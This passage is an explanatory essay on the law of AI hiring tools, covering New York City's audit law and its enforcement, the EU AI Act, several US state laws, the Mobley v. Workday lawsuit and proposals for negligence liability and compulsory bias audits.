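In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. These instances are only potential violations, since the staff also had to judge whether the law covered each tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk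 for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. A complaint system was likely to miss violations because applicants seldom know that a tool screened them. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

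Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, possibly because of the law. A count of audits cannot measure this effect. Avoiding the tools protects applicants from a biased model but sends them back to recruiters, whose decisions nobody has to audit.

### Laws that require a process

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The vendor must identify risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It must also examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people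 to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell applicants that the system is being used. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act therefore accepts that some risk will remain, and it sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring models. This avoids a conflict with European courts, which have no fixed threshold for discrimination, but it leaves the vendor to decide what is acceptable. The vendor also normally carries out the required assessment of a hiring system itself, without an outside body. A vendor could complete every document and still sell a model that penalises applicants for mentioning softball, if nobody thought to look for that proxy.

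The documents would still show a regulator or a court what the vendor looked for, when it learned of a problem, and what it did next. In this respect they resemble an assurance case, but the vendor has to produce them even if no one wants a persuasive argument.

US states have combined rules about process with liability in different ways:

- **Colorado** passed an act in 2024 that asked vendors and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by automated systems. It presumed that an employer had taken reasonable care if the employer followed listed steps, such as a yearly impact assessment. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, before anyone had to comply.
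- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results.
- **Illinois** has, since January 2026, forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes (zip codes) as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring.
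- **Connecticut** has, since 1 October 2026, barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Illinois's ban on one named proxy is easy to check, since an auditor can look for postcodes among a model's inputs. But a model with thousands of inputs will have many other proxies that no statute lists. California's approach seems more promising. It doesn't fix the test in advance, but it gives an employer a reason to test thoroughly, because bad testing gains the employer little. However, nobody learns whether the testing was good enough until somebody sues.

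### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US lawsuit about hiring models is against a vendor rather than an employer. Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued it in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

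In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a software vendor can be liable under US discrimination laws (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). These laws cover employers and their agents, and a vendor acts as an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants. A company that makes spreadsheets is not an agent just because an employer uses one to filter out older applicants, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software does take part.

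Lin's main reason was that there would otherwise be a gap in responsibility. At the hearing, she had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool would not know this, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be.

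The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. His disparate impact claims could continue, because at that stage he needed only plausible allegations. A hundred rejections would be weak proof at a trial. If 2 per cent of applications for such jobs led to an interview, and the decisions were independent, someone whom every employer treated fairly would still have about a 13 per cent chance of getting no interviews from 100 applications. If 5 per cent did, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. Proof of a disparity requires figures for other applicants, which Mobley did not have.

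In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite others over forty to join his age discrimination claim. Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants, so there could be no group of people it had denied a recommendation. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which labels an applicant's fit for a job as strong, good, fair or low. Workday also objected to the size of the group. It had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, a law firm's blog. Lin replied that an accusation of widespread discrimination is not a reason to leave people uninformed.

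This ruling also required little evidence. Lin applied a standard close to plausibility, and the only immediate consequence was that potential members would receive a notice. In March 2026 she decided that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal that decision, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

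Between those decisions, in June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, describe the order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that a vendor is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring. She rejected a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

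### Qualifications and proxies

The June order also let a claim about proxies continue. Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, alleges that hiring tools can screen people out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* gives gaps in employment as an example. Workday told ITPro that its tools assess applicants' qualifications and do not use characteristics such as race, age and disability, and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

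Hughes could be right even if Workday's first statement is true. Suppose a model scores work history, which is a job qualification, by giving applicants a point for each of the past ten years they were in work. Someone who spent two of those years being treated for cancer scores 8, while a colleague with the same skills scores 10, although the model has no information about anyone's health. Workday could reply that recent experience is relevant to the job, which is often true. A court would then have to consider how much that experience matters, as it would with the written rule about employment gaps.

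Workday's second statement is harder to assess, because the plaintiffs cannot see the tests. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests were meant to inform legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the existence of tests does not waive the privilege.

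One reasonable argument for this protection is that lawyers might advise companies not to test if rejected applicants could always demand the results. But a test that nobody outside the company can examine gives an applicant little reason to trust the model. Workday's public claim is close to "we tested for bias and found none". It omits the measure, groups, population and date a critic would need to check it. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers, so more companies may make such claims.

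The plaintiffs have also had difficulty getting other evidence. Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' application data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. But she ordered Workday to produce government filings about its workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

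### The evidence so far

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent everyone the tools had screened, possibly millions of people. According to the Duane Morris podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they claim in their motion that the disparity in rejections was more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

Those numbers make chance an implausible explanation, but they do not measure how large the disparities are. If two groups each contain a million applicants and 20 per cent of one group pass, a gap of 18 standard deviations means that about 19 per cent of the other group pass, an impact ratio of 0.95. If each group has only 10,000 applicants, the same 18 standard deviations means that about 10.8 per cent of the other group pass, a ratio of 0.54. Standard deviations also do not identify the cause of a gap, which could have been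 the employers' recruiters or differences in qualifications.

Workday replied on 10 November in two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It asks Lin to refuse to certify the class and to break up the age discrimination group of more than 15,000 people. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people. The features came from two companies, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities.

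The ages are missing because employers keep protected characteristics out of hiring data. An employer that does not record age cannot feed it to a model, but it also cannot easily check whether the model rejects older people. An analyst could estimate age from graduation dates, such as that of Mobley's 1995 degree, though with some errors.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that a rejection shows the software's influence. But the similarity doesn't show that the software had no effect, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing impact ratios at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on, while allowing for changes in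 who applied.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. As of late November 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone. More than three years of litigation have mostly settled whom applicants can sue and what they can demand to see.

### Negligence and compulsory audits

In *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), the philosopher Andrés Páez proposes letting applicants sue for negligence, to make employers look for discrimination before anyone sues. Applicants can rarely prove intent when a model fitted to data discriminates, and an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing that the model predicts job performance. Páez argues that employers have a duty of care and should be liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against discrimination they could have foreseen.

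This standard suits systems that nobody can guarantee, because it depends on what the employer did, not on whether the model is perfect. To decide which steps are reasonable, the US judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would cost 50 women $10,000 each. The expected harm is 0.1 × 50 × $10,000 = $50,000, so an employer that skips the test is negligent. If the fault would affect only one member of a small ethnic group, the expected harm is $1,000 and the employer may skip the test. Hand's comparison would therefore give the least protection to small groups, which are also the most expensive to test for. A court could avoid this by treating discrimination as more than a financial loss.

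Negligence would also leave some victims without a remedy. If an employer took every reasonable step and the model still rejected a woman because of a hobby, she would have no claim. Under disparate impact law, the employer's care is not a defence, so negligence would work better as an addition to that law than as a replacement.

Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argues in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021) that employers should be required to audit their hiring systems. She also supports outside certification and wants the systems designed to keep the records that auditors need. A rejected applicant cannot see how a model treated other people, so it makes sense to place the burden on the party that has the data.

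New York City's experience shows that requiring audits is not enough. Its law lets employers decide whether they are covered, leaves them to publish the results, and gives them reasons to hide bad ones. A better law could define its scope by what the software does, require employers to send every audit to a regulator, and make them investigate any large disparity. It might also temporarily bar plaintiffs from using an employer's own audit against it in court if the employer fixes the problem. Applicants whom the model had already rejected could reasonably object, since they would lose some of the best evidence for their claims.

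### When enforcement changes but the model does not

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and the private plaintiffs in *Mobley* still rely on it. On Duane Morris's podcast, Maatman described the order as outlawing disparate impact theory, at least for actions by the EEOC. The EEOC has also moved to rescind its guidance on the four-fifths rule.

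The order has less effect on cases of open discrimination. Wright and colleagues mention a case that the EEOC settled in 2023, in which software had rejected all older applicants. An agency that ignores disparate impact can still pursue an employer for that. But most of the discrimination expected from fitted models comes through proxies, and federal agencies have cut back enforcement against that kind.

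Suppose an employer has used the same résumé scorer since 2024, with an impact ratio of 0.7 for women throughout. In 2024 the EEOC might have investigated and brought a case on the women's behalf. In 2026 a rejected woman would probably have to find a lawyer and gather the evidence herself. If a vendor points out that no federal agency has ever acted against its product, that is even weaker evidence now than it was in 2024 that the product does not discriminate.

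The retreat may also affect what employers publish in New York City. If employers kept low impact ratios out of the published audits because they feared the EEOC, more low ratios should now appear. If they mainly feared private lawsuits, little will change, because applicants can still use a published ratio in court.
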